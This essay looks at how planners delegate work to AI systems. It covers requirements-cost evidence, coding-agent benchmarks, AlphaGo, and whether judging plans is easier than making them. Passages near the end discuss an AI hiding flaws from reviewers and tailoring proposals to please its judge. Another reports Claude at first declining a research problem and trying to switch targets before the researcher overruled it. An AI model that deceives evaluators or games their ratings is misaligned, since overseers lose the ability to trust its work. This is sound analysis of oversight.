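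A sensible shortcut can become a mistake when the worker improves. Suppose the manager would need a week to discover the trouble with the promised dates. The discovery is worth twice as much with a perfect worker as with a half-effective one, so the week may be worth spending only with the perfect one.

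## Are mistakes in requirements the costliest mistakes in software?

Software has the longest record of some people specifying what to build and others building it. Software textbooks commonly teach that a mistake in the specification costs up to a hundred times more to fix late than early. The evidence for that figure is old and thin, and the largest later study found no increase close to that size. But that study covers only the work before delivery, and people may not find out that they asked for the wrong thing until they start using the program.

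### How a wrong requirement spreads

Suppose the furniture shop requires a new program to text the customer an hour before the van arrives. The designer takes "the customer" to mean whoever paid, and gives each order one phone number. The programmer writes code that texts that number. The tester works from the same requirement, checks that the payer's phone receives the message, and passes the program. But the shop sells a lot of sofas to landlords, so the text reaches a landlord at the office while the tenant is out.

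The manager could have prevented this on the first day with a few extra words. After release, the shop has to add a second phone number to the order form, the database and the code, write new tests, and have someone call around to get the tenants' numbers for existing orders. The original tests didn't catch the mistake because they contained it too.

Barry Boehm, an engineer at the defence contractor TRW, made this argument famous. In *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, Boehm (1983) explains that a team that finds a problem late has to rework and retest a large stock of designs, code, documents and training material. He thought requirements were the hardest part of a project to repair later and the easiest to skimp on, because starting to write code creates an illusion of progress. His remedy was to ask whether a tester could check each requirement. A tester can check that a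 system answers within two seconds, but not that it gives a "real-time response". This question catches many vague requirements, but it would not have caught the shop's mistake, because "text the customer" sounds easy to check.

### Where the hundredfold figure comes from

Boehm first reported the effect in 1976 and charted it in his 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*. The well-known chart combined figures from large systems at IBM, TRW, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) reports that the chart shows costs rising about a hundredfold on large projects, even before delivery, and much less on small ones. The data points are not public, and for two of the four sources it is unclear whether "cost" means hours of work or money.

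Boehm later qualified the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive, and explained that they had added "often" deliberately. They put the ratio nearer 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. They also thought good design could greatly reduce it on large critical systems by confining most fixes to small, separate parts of the program.

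*What we have learned about fighting defects* (Shull, Basili and colleagues, 2002) drew on workshops with people from industry. According to Menzies and colleagues, participants from Toshiba and IBM put the ratio of late to early repair effort on large projects at 137 and 117, but did not provide the data. NASA figures for some less critical kinds of defect showed almost no increase, from 1.2 hours early in a project to 1.5 hours late. By then the claim applied mainly to severe defects on large projects, but the unqualified version kept circulating.

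Laurent Bossavit, who wrote *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, traced the citations back to their sources. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), he concluded that Boehm's few sources had been misrepresented and that one of them found a 2 to 1 ratio in the opposite direction. His note *Rubric* examines a popular textbook by Roger Pressman, which puts the cost of fixing an error at 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Pressman prefaced these numbers with "assume" and cited course notes from an "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". According to Slashdot, Bossavit found that the institute was an internal training programme and that any project data behind the numbers dated from 1981 or earlier.

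Menzies and colleagues found much the same pattern. Nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. A NASA paper presented nine sets of figures as study results, but only the set from Boehm's book was based on real project data, and four were made-up examples.

Poor citation doesn't show that the effect is absent. The same NASA paper reported a steep rise in the cost of fixing mistakes in five of the agency's own projects, and a 1995 report from the telecoms company Nortel found one between testing and use by customers. However, Boehm first described the effect when programmers still used punch cards, and a change that took days then may take minutes with modern tools.

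### Cost per mistake, total cost and the cost of delay

The hundredfold claim mixes up several questions. Suppose a project makes 5 requirements mistakes that take 20 hours each to fix, and 200 coding mistakes that take one hour each. Each requirements mistake takes twenty times as long to fix as a coding mistake, but the coding mistakes take twice as much time in total. Neither comparison shows whether fixing a mistake later takes longer. People might spend the 20 hours arguing about what the program should do, and the argument might have taken just as long on the first day.

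Bossavit's *Diseased disciplines* distinguishes between two charts that people use to support the claim. One plots the cost of fixing a requirements mistake against the phase in which someone discovers it. The other groups mistakes by the phase in which someone made them, and compares the cost of fixing each kind after release with the cost of fixing it straight away.

The evidence on total cost is fairly weak. Boehm reported that requirements and design mistakes outnumber coding mistakes on large projects, but he counted the two together. Boehm and Basili estimated that projects spend 40 to 50% of their effort on avoidable rework, and named hastily specified requirements as one of the two major sources of that rework. They gave no separate figure for requirements.

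The evidence on delay is much better. Menzies and colleagues analysed 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, with 47,376 logged defects. Teams recorded their time in minutes, and for each review or test the researchers divided the time spent by the number of mistakes removed. The table gives the results for mistakes made in the requirements.

| Where the team removed the mistake | Median time per fix (minutes) | Time exceeded by the slowest tenth (minutes) |
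| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design review | 10 | 34 |
| Test of a single component | 10 | 40 |
| Test of the components together | 33 | 95 |
| Test of the whole system | 24 | 126 |

The times vary so much that the differences between these rows are not statistically significant, though the typical fix did take about two and a half times as long once the team was testing the components together. None of the increases here comes close to the 40-fold to 100-fold increases that Boehm's charts show before delivery.

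The projects were mostly small, with a median team size of six people and a median duration of 61 days. All used the Team Software Process, which stresses early reviews and comes from the institute that employed two of the researchers. The teams removed 44% of their defects before coding, and about a quarter of all fixes only changed documentation. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may still exist in very large systems or badly run projects. The Shape of Code's *increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021), a blog post on similar data, finds an upward trend but dismisses the very large ratios as discredited folklore. In one safety-critical project, delay made little difference and who did the fixing mattered more, according to The Shape of Code (2017).

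The more serious gap is that the data stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that Boehm's charts already show a steep rise before that point, so the rise should have appeared in their data. This is a good answer to Boehm's curve, but it doesn't address the case of the shop's landlords. Everyone who worked on the text-message program shared the same misunderstanding, so none of their reviews or tests would have exposed it. The published results leave out any group with fewer than 30 examples, and they include no group for requirements mistakes found when users tried the program. The study is strong evidence that mistakes a team can find for itself stay fairly cheap to fix, but very weak evidence about mistakes that only outsiders can find.

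Boehm's curve is still taught despite the criticism. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2021) reports that all four textbooks its writer checked taught that the cost of fixing a problem rises exponentially with delay. The Project Management Institute's *Cost of Change on Software Teams* still presents the curve as a discovery that holds for modern teams.

### What coding agents get wrong

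When people use coding agents, a person specifies and an AI builds, and the session logs record when each requirement appeared. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents, each running on six models, on 163 real tasks from the histories of 31 software projects. On average, each request left out about four and a half points that mattered to the solution. For example, one user complained that importing tab-separated files stripped spaces from the ends of entries, but did not mention that comma-separated files had to keep working as before.

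The agents solved 31.5% of the tasks on average, and the best pairing of agent and model solved 49.7%. For each failure, another AI model identified the earliest stage where the agent went wrong. Depending on the pairing, 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs failed at working out the requirements, 5.5% to 17.8% at planning the change, and 7.4% to 37.4% at writing the code. Across all pairings, requirements and planning accounted for about two thirds of the failures.

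Assigning each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong favours requirements, because they come first. An agent that misread the request and then wrote bad code counts only as having misread the request. The points the agents missed were also rather different from a manager's wrong subgoal. The agents were best at recognising what a request was for, and worse at things like naming conventions and the meaning of data fields, which a colleague who knew the code would take for granted. Stronger models than those Zhou and colleagues tested are now available.

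In real sessions, however, Tang and colleagues traced only 15% of the episodes in which a developer pushed back to an incomplete or ambiguous instruction, and 36% to an agent's failure to follow a clear one. They could not tell the cause in 27%. These labels are rough, since two human annotators agreed on the cause only 65% of the time. In 90.5% of the episodes the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust, and in just 11 episodes the agent did damage that was hard to reverse. But the data include only episodes in which the developer noticed something wrong and complained, so they would leave out a developer who asked for the wrong thing and got it.

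*Requirements After the First Edit* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which Vaughan describes in *The 2× Rework Tax*, comes closest to Boehm's question. The researchers replayed 3,553 sessions from *SWE-chat*, a collection of real sessions with coding agents, and looked for requirements that users stated after the agent had started editing. About a fifth of the sessions had at least one. In the five edits after such a requirement, agents deleted or replaced 57.5 of their own lines on average, compared with 29.4 after other edits in the same sessions, a ratio of 1.96. With stricter matching, the ratio fell to 1.66, and its margin of error just included 1, which would mean no difference. In a validation check, only 40% of the lines counted as discarded really were.

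The same researchers asked whether a requirement takes more work the later it arrives. Their main comparison put the ratio of late to early at 1.19, which could easily be chance, though a later analysis of the more complete cases gave 1.48. In an experiment with 25 tasks, they gave agents a constraint either at the start or in a second round. The agents that got it late rewrote 9.3 lines in that round, against 0.1 for the others, and passed 92.9% of the final tests instead of 95.0%. One of the two agents rewrote less code overall when it got the constraint late, because it overbuilt when it had the constraint from the start. Late requirements do cause rework, but the increase looks much closer to double than to a hundredfold.

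### Who left it out?

Responsibility depends partly on where the missing information was. For every point that a request left out, Zhou and colleagues required evidence in the project's own files, so a careful agent could in principle have found it. But they knew how the developers had eventually solved each problem, which makes such evidence much easier to spot. Given identical requests and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex failed on requirements in 26.4% of its runs and Claude Code in 40.5%. If the requests alone caused these failures, the two rates should be closer. However, both agents solved about 40% of the tasks, so part of the gap may reflect how the judging model sorted failures.

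Searching the shop's code would not reveal the landlords. Only the manager or the sales staff know about them, and they may not think of them until a delivery goes wrong. Jiang and colleagues classed 82% of the late requirements whose origin they could identify as preferences, and 16% as reactions to what the agent had built. Vaughan's conclusion that users could almost always have stated these preferences at the start seems too strong. The business students needed a list to bring to mind half of the objectives they cared about, and a developer may likewise only notice a preference once an agent goes against it.

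Requirements also keep changing during development. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) looked at features that developers built over more than one session with an agent. Of 40 follow-up sessions, 33 brought substantial new or changed requirements. Boehm and Basili acknowledged in 2001 that requirements for highly interactive programs emerge as users try out prototypes, and they warned against counting every such change as an avoidable mistake.

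The distinction between planning loss and execution loss divides responsibility a little oddly here. If the manager orders a text to whoever paid, even a perfect worker will text the landlord, so the shortfall is planning loss. If the manager orders a text to "the customer", a worker might happen to pick the tenant, so texting the landlord counts as execution loss, though no amount of skill would reliably prevent it. The worker could ask, but in *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark built from real freelance jobs, asking the client closed only part of the gap between incomplete and complete requirements.

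Giving agents the correct requirements may not help much either. In *Take It From Here* (2026), agents that took over existing software projects with the full project history delivered everything required in 4.95% of cases. When the researchers gave them the correct, up-to-date requirements, this rose only to 8.11%. The share of successful builds rose from 59% to 96%, but the share that passed the tests for the new behaviour rose only from 6.3% to 9.0%. Execution was still the bigger obstacle, at least on those tasks.

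### When rebuilding is cheap

Boehm's argument depends on the labour of redoing designs, code and documents, and agents have made much of that labour very cheap. Runs in *SWE-RPG* averaged $1.59 and 8.5 minutes, including failures. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents worked on code changes that broke a project's rules, at an average cost of $0.06 to $1.73 per change, depending on the model and whether it got outside feedback.

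When mistakes cost less to fix, less care is worth taking at the start. Suppose the manager could spend two hours, worth $60, asking the drivers what might go wrong with the text messages, and there is a one in five chance that someone mentions the landlords. If programmers would later charge $4,000 to fix the mistake, the conversation saves $800 on average and is well worth having. If an agent can fix it for $20, the conversation saves $4 on average, less than it costs, and the manager should build the program and see what happens.

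But the mistake costs the shop more than the price of the repair. If the shop loses $2,000 on failed deliveries before anyone connects them with the texts, the conversation saves $404 on average and is worthwhile again. Cheap rebuilding doesn't reduce that loss, which depends on how long the shop takes to notice. People still have to do the noticing, and a worker with a short horizon has no reason to help. The mistakes that cost least to leave until later are therefore those that show up at once and harm nobody outside the team, such as an ugly order form.

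Some decisions also stay hard to change because other things depend on them. Menzies and colleagues suggest that Boehm's effect may still hold for the basic design of something like an aircraft carrier, while the smaller programs on board can change freely. For the shop, such a decision might be to identify each household by the payer's phone number in records it shares with a warehouse and a finance company. An agent could rewrite the shop's own code in an afternoon, but the other two firms would have to agree to change theirs.

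Agents can also break working features when they make changes. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) tested agents on projects whose requirements kept growing. They carried out a new request on the first attempt in 77.3% of cases, but 11.4% of the requirements that had been working failed a later check. When agents learned that a stage had failed, they got everything right within two more attempts only 15.4% of the time. A shop that keeps changing its requirements has to keep checking that the old messages still go out, and that checking may soon cost more than the rebuilding.

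## What is lost when only the worker could have seen the better plan?

The shop's manager could have found the problem with the promised dates by asking the sales staff. But some plans are beyond the planner, because they take more skill than the planner has or depend on facts that can be learned only during the work.

Suppose correcting the dates would prevent 90 late deliveries a week and routing at most 60, but a system with far more skill at logistics than anyone at the shop could find a scheme that prevents 110. The planning loss from choosing routing is then 50. The manager could have avoided 30 of that by thinking harder or asking around, but not the other 20.

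### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. AlphaGo had first learned from thousands of expert games and then by playing against itself.

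On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, placing a black stone diagonally next to a white stone in a fairly open area on the right-hand side. The white stone was on the fourth line from the edge and the black one on the fifth. Conventional teaching advised against this move because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side. AlphaGo also had to leave a group of its own stones at the bottom of the board to play there.

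After AlphaGo's move, one commentator double-checked his screens in case there had been a mistake, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*. Fan Hui, a European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, at first found the move odd. He then told Wired, "It's not a human move," as quoted in The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google's AI play Go* (2016). Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply and lost the game. Google used AlphaGo's own calculations to put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

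Now imagine a person directing AlphaGo by subgoals. They would ask for things that Go players have names for, such as defending the stones at the bottom or attacking a weak group. A worker told to defend the bottom would have played at the bottom, and played well. Move 37 made sense only as part of a judgment about the whole board, and the person's judgment of the whole board was worse than AlphaGo's. They could have left room for the move by ordering the program to win the game, but then AlphaGo would have been the planner. (An overseer who had to approve each move beforehand might well have turned it down, which is part of the price of approval feedback.)

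The move's value is less clear. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, called it the critical move of the game. An Younggil, a professional player, admired Lee's reply and thought control of the game changed hands several times afterwards. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later program, would have played another exchange first and then the same move. So it was a good move that hardly any human would have considered, but a single game can't show how much worse AlphaGo would have done without it.

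Lee won the fourth game with a move that Google also rated at 1 in 10,000. People sometimes find plans that convention rules out, so there is no sharp line between what a planner could and couldn't have thought of.

### Facts that only appear on the spot

A skilled planner can still lack the facts. The economist Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) makes this argument against central planning of an economy. Hayek granted that a board of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place and is scattered among many people. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling the empty space on cargo steamers.

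Hayek thought that such facts could not reach a central board as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to the decision. Circumstances also change daily, so someone has to act on the facts promptly. He concluded that planners must leave these decisions to the "man on the spot". That person also needs to know how a choice affects everyone else, and can learn this from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, though most of them don't know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it.

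The point about statistics applies poorly to an AI worker, which can describe what it found in as many words as it needs, but the point about time applies well. Suppose the route worker learns at two o'clock that a supplier's lorry will leave for home at three, half empty, and pass six of the shop's addresses on the way. If the manager reads reports at five, even a perfect report comes too late. The trouble with the promised dates, however, lasts for months, so a report on it would still be useful on Friday.

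Attention is also limited. If fifty workers each report forty things a day, nobody will read all 2,000, so the workers have to choose which ones to mention. To choose well, they need to know what the manager would care about, including projects the manager hasn't thought of.

The manager can help by giving the worker something like a price, such as telling them that a late delivery costs the shop $50. The worker could then pay $60 for space on the lorry if that prevented two late deliveries, without asking anyone. The figure serves the same purpose as the values that Dietterich's programmer attached to the two exits, and the worker can use it without looking beyond today. But a market price reflects the choices of many people who each know something, while the $50 is one person's estimate, and any error in it remains until the manager corrects it.

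Hayek's argument doesn't support handing all the planning to one AI system either. Such a system could read far more reports than a manager can, so it would miss less information because of limited attention. But if nobody has written down why the sales staff promise impossible dates, the system won't have that information.

### Discoveries inside and outside the subgoal

A route worker that notices the traffic near the stadium can act on it at once, because avoiding traffic is part of planning routes. This kind of discovery brings the shop closer to its planning ceiling. But if the worker notices that no route could keep the promised dates, the discovery doesn't help until the manager changes the order.

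An attack on a digital signature scheme called HAWK shows how much a worker can discover inside a subgoal. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message, and HAWK was a candidate in a US government competition for schemes that would withstand quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher and several copies of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview looked for a better attack. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas.

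HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular arrangement of points in a space with many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but had left open whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. One copy of the model looked into the idea and gave up too early, but another made it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

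The researcher didn't need to know about the symmetry, because the subgoal was broad enough to include it. An order to write faster code for the best existing attack would have left it out. So planners can benefit from skill they don't have if they pick a worthwhile target and don't dictate the method. It helped that the attack runs from start to finish on a computer, so the researcher could see that it worked.

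In the same project, another researcher asked Claude to improve the best attack on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. At first Claude would not engage with the problem because it thought improvement was impossible. Later it wanted to switch to a different cipher, but the researcher refused. Some days afterwards it found a technique that made the attack 200 to 800 times faster. The researcher was right to reject the worker's proposed subgoal, at least in the sense that the original target led to a faster attack, though nobody knows what the other cipher would have yielded.

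### Can planners catch up?

If people can learn from the plans they missed, the loss may shrink over time. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal representations for patterns behind its plans. They kept those that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that showed up more clearly in AlphaZero's games than in human ones.

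The better plan can be far from human habit. In one chess puzzle, most players would press their attack on the enemy king with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back and began to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This took the pressure off the king but was the only way to keep AlphaZero's advantage.

The grandmasters first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

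| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. With four people and no comparison group, this is only a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. The researchers had also chosen concepts that looked teachable, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's skill people could acquire.

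There is much more data on Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, KataGo chose its own best move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after its move and after the human's. If it gave its own move 55% and the human's 52%, the human's move scored 97 out of 100.

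The quality of professional Go play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose noticeably after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs. Players also left known sequences earlier in their games. Before 2016, a player's first move outside the known sequences scored about 0.6 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was about 0.1.

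The players seem to have learned something more general instead of just memorising the programs' moves. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, and by then nearly every game has reached a position that no one has seen before. The timing makes the programs the likely cause, but every professional lived through the same change, so the study has no comparison group without AI.

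The best human Go player still can't match the programs. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, but with a two-stone head start worth about 18 points. The Go teacher Nate Morse tells Lantz in *Go lives* that Shin got through a very complicated fight in the second game because he had memorised the answers from KataGo. Morse thinks Shin even calculated better than the program, and that the remaining gap is in judging which of two positions is better. He also thinks KataGo's settings made it less aggressive than it should have been, so the result may overstate human strength.

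AlphaGo and AlphaZero could teach people something because their developers let them plan whole games. If they had only carried out subgoals chosen by grandmasters, they would probably have produced far fewer moves worth studying. Planners in other fields may need to let an AI plan freely where mistakes are harmless, such as in a simulation of the shop's deliveries, and then study what it does. Go players can also use a lesson in their next game, while a company that chooses one new warehouse in twenty years gains much less from learning that it should have chosen another.

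### Plans nobody tried

The shop's records will show what routing prevented, but not what a different project would have prevented. The shop could give two branches different projects and compare the results, but only if someone has already thought of both projects.

Shin and colleagues could measure the loss in Go because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and because KataGo can estimate the value of a move that nobody played. The records of the earlier games existed in 2015, but no program could score them this way then, and people could have mistaken 66 years of steady play for play near the limit of what is possible. Even KataGo's figures probably understate the loss, because KataGo does not play perfectly and because it scores each move from the position the players had actually reached, without considering better positions they might have reached.

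Few fields have a judge like that. The records of HAWK's two years of review would have looked much the same whether the scheme was sound or had an undiscovered flaw. We also can't tell from famous cases how often people miss something. Move 37 is well known because someone let an AI try it and it worked. Strange plans that failed get less attention, and good plans that no manager ordered get none.

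## Is it easier to choose a good plan than to make one?

The shop's manager never thought of correcting the promised dates, but might have picked that project at once from a list. One remedy for a planner's limited imagination is to have an AI propose ten plans, or a hundred, and let the manager pick one. The limit is then the manager's ability to judge plans rather than to invent them. How much this helps depends on the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer or plan and recognising one.

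### The case that checking is easier

In December 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that people could hand much safety research to AI and spend their own time evaluating it, because evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Football fans can tell which team is ahead without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Companies put far less effort into judging their employees than the employees put into their jobs. Most computer scientists also believe that solutions to a large class of mathematical problems are much easier to check than to find.

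Leike's most relevant example is research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes perhaps a thousand hours, and reviewing it takes about twelve in total. Separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, compared with 62.5% if each accepted a quarter of the papers at random. This modest improvement over chance suggests that reviewers can recognize some of the quality of a paper they could not have written that quickly.

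Leike also lists exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Shoppers can't test what is in a nutritional supplement without a laboratory, and the market is full of bad ones.

### A program that stops

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI safety researcher John Wentworth objects that the mathematical argument is nearly circular. He points out that the argument covers problems in a class called NP, where checking is easier than solving because the class contains, roughly, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops running. Anyone can do this with a single line that prints a word, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

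Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a person who delegates work doesn't need to check every possible program, only the ones they receive. If it isn't clear that a program stops, they can ask for a clearer one. Similarly, someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall doesn't need to measure one that is barely over six inches, because they can ask for a taller one.

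The worker can also supply evidence. One commenter gave the example of a number made by multiplying two large primes, which is easy to produce but very hard to recognise. If the worker includes the two primes, though, a computer can check the claim quickly.

The shop's manager can likewise refuse any plan whose merits they can't follow. This protects the shop, but it can also mean rejecting good plans. A person who rejected every puzzling move would have rejected AlphaGo's move 37. Under this rule, the manager can get at most the best plan whose merits someone can show them. That plan may be far better than any the manager would think of, but worse than the best plan on the list.

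Wentworth answered that checking gets much harder when the other party is trying to fool you. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and that hardly anyone would dare to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would dare to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat. He granted that it is very hard to confirm that software has no security holes, because an attacker can hide one anywhere. But he argued that if a second AI points to a hole, a person can usually confirm it is there, and he asked for examples of holes that are hard to confirm.

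Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples was very weak evidence, because people would mostly miss them, and he suggested looking at a contest for deliberately confusing code. Christiano had looked at entries in a similar contest, for innocent-looking code that does something malicious, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He also suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to notice, then ten hours, then a hundred. Christiano's reply seems sufficient for an AI that proposes plans in good faith, but if the AI hides flaws, it depends on another AI being able and willing to find them.

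In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth gives a broader objection that doesn't involve deceit. He claims that if he researched almost any object in his house, such as the keyboard or the fridge, he would find it worse than it should be in ways he hadn't known to look for. The makers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects people to have the same problem with work they delegate to AI, because they don't know what to pay attention to. He adds that nobody could write a test for whether a fridge best serves their own long-term values, since they don't know those values well enough.

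Bond and colleagues' finding that students left out half of the objectives they cared about supports him in part. But the students recognised the missing objectives on a list, so an AI that supplied the list along with the plans would remove some of the difficulty. The household goods show that checking is hard, but not that it is as hard as making, since a buyer who can't spot a bad fridge couldn't build a better one. The manager gains something from a list of plans if he or she can judge them better than chance, and the gain depends on how much better.

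### What a noisy judge gains

Suppose an AI proposes plans that would prevent an average of 40 late deliveries a week if the workers carried them out perfectly, with a standard deviation s (a measure of how widely the plans vary) of 20. The manager scores each plan, and the scores have a correlation r with the plans' true quality, where 1 means that they rank the plans perfectly and 0 means that they are worthless. If quality and scores both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a manager with r = 0.3 picks the better of two plans about 60% of the time, and one with r = 0.8 does so about 80% of the time.

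A score partly reflects quality and partly reflects other things, such as the manager's mood or how well the plan reads. So a plan that scores one standard deviation above average is, on average, only r standard deviations better than average. The manager picks the plan with the highest score. If n is the number of plans, the expected gain over an average plan is therefore

gain = r × s × Eₙ

where Eₙ is the expected highest value among n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* describes several ways to compute it. The exact formula, which follows from the one in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), is

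Eₙ = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. The formula multiplies each value x by the chance that one of the n draws lands there and the other n − 1 fall below it, then adds up the results. E₁₀ is about 1.54 and E₁₀₀ about 2.51. The table gives the gain and, in brackets, the number of late deliveries the shop prevents.

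| Judge's correlation with true quality | Best of 10 plans | Best of 100 plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 (40) | 0 (40) |
| 0.3 | 0.46s (49) | 0.75s (55) |
| 0.8 | 1.23s (65) | 2.01s (80) |
| 1 | 1.54s (71) | 2.51s (90) |

Having more plans to choose from is a poor substitute for judging them well. Going from 10 plans to 100 raises the gain from choosing by only 63%, whatever the judge's skill. A judge with r = 0.3 would need to choose from roughly 30,000 plans to do as well as a judge with r = 0.8 choosing from 10.

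The manager should also expect the chosen plan to be worse than it looks. With ten plans and r = 0.3, the winner looks 1.54 standard deviations better than the average plan but is, on average, only 0.46 better. This happens even if the AI is honest, because luck usually accounts for part of the highest score.

Better proposals help even a poor judge, because r affects only the gain from choosing, not the average quality of the proposals. If a better AI raises the average plan from 40 late deliveries prevented to 60, a manager with r = 0.3 who chooses among ten plans prevents 69, more than a manager with r = 0.8 would have prevented using the old list. Even a manager who picks at random gets 60 on average. In that case, however, the AI has done the planning, and the shop depends on its good intentions much as if it had handed over the whole problem.

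The formula also assumes that the proposals are independent, and proposals from one AI system may not be. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people invented a toy from a brick and a fan. Of the ideas people had with ChatGPT's help, 94% overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas people had without ChatGPT were all different. A hundred plans that are mostly variations on four or five ideas give the manager much less to choose from than the table suggests.

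The formula fails if the AI designs its proposals to please the judge. At r = 0.3, quality accounts for only 9% of the variation in the manager's scores. An AI that wants its plan picked can improve the plan or improve the other things that affect the score, such as the charts and the confident tone. If those are easier to improve, scores will rise while quality stays the same, and quality will fall if the AI has to sacrifice some of it for appearance. A correlation measured on ordinary plans then can't be used to predict the quality of these. This is Goodhart's law again, with the manager's opinion as the measure. Leike similarly concedes that plans built to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than others. Training an AI on people's ratings of its work pushes it toward pleasing the judge, even if nobody intends that.

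### How well people judge AI-made ideas

The best evidence on r comes from studies of research ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Some wrote ideas, and others rated these alongside AI-written ones without knowing which was which. The raters thought the AI's ideas were more novel but slightly less feasible.

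In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested whether these ratings held up once the ideas were carried out. They assigned 43 of the ideas at random to 43 experts, who each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average overall scores out of 10.

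| Source of the idea | Before anyone tried it | After | Correlation between the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI (24 ideas) | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |
| People (19 ideas) | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 |

The AI's ideas started out ahead and ended up behind, although the final difference is small enough to be due to chance. The correlations are more relevant to the formula, and both are close to zero. If r were really zero, an expert who picked the highest-rated idea would do no better than one who picked at random.

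There are good reasons to think the true correlation is higher. With so few ideas, a true correlation of 0.3 could easily have produced a result like the one for human ideas, and could just about have produced the one for AI ideas. The later reviews are also imperfect measures of quality, and some experts will have carried out their ideas better than others, both of which would weaken the measured correlation. The AI's ideas came from an old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models probably have better ideas, but that wouldn't make the reviewers better at judging them.

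The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. Before the experiments, they often assumed an idea would work. One wrote that an AI's proposal was worth accepting at any conference "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Afterwards they noticed that methods barely beat simpler ones, needed too much computing, or lacked proper comparisons. Another proposal won praise for its plan to have native speakers judge the results, but the expert who carried it out had to replace them with an AI judge, and a later reviewer counted that as a weakness. Such changes affected six AI ideas and no human ones, but leaving out those six did not close the gap.

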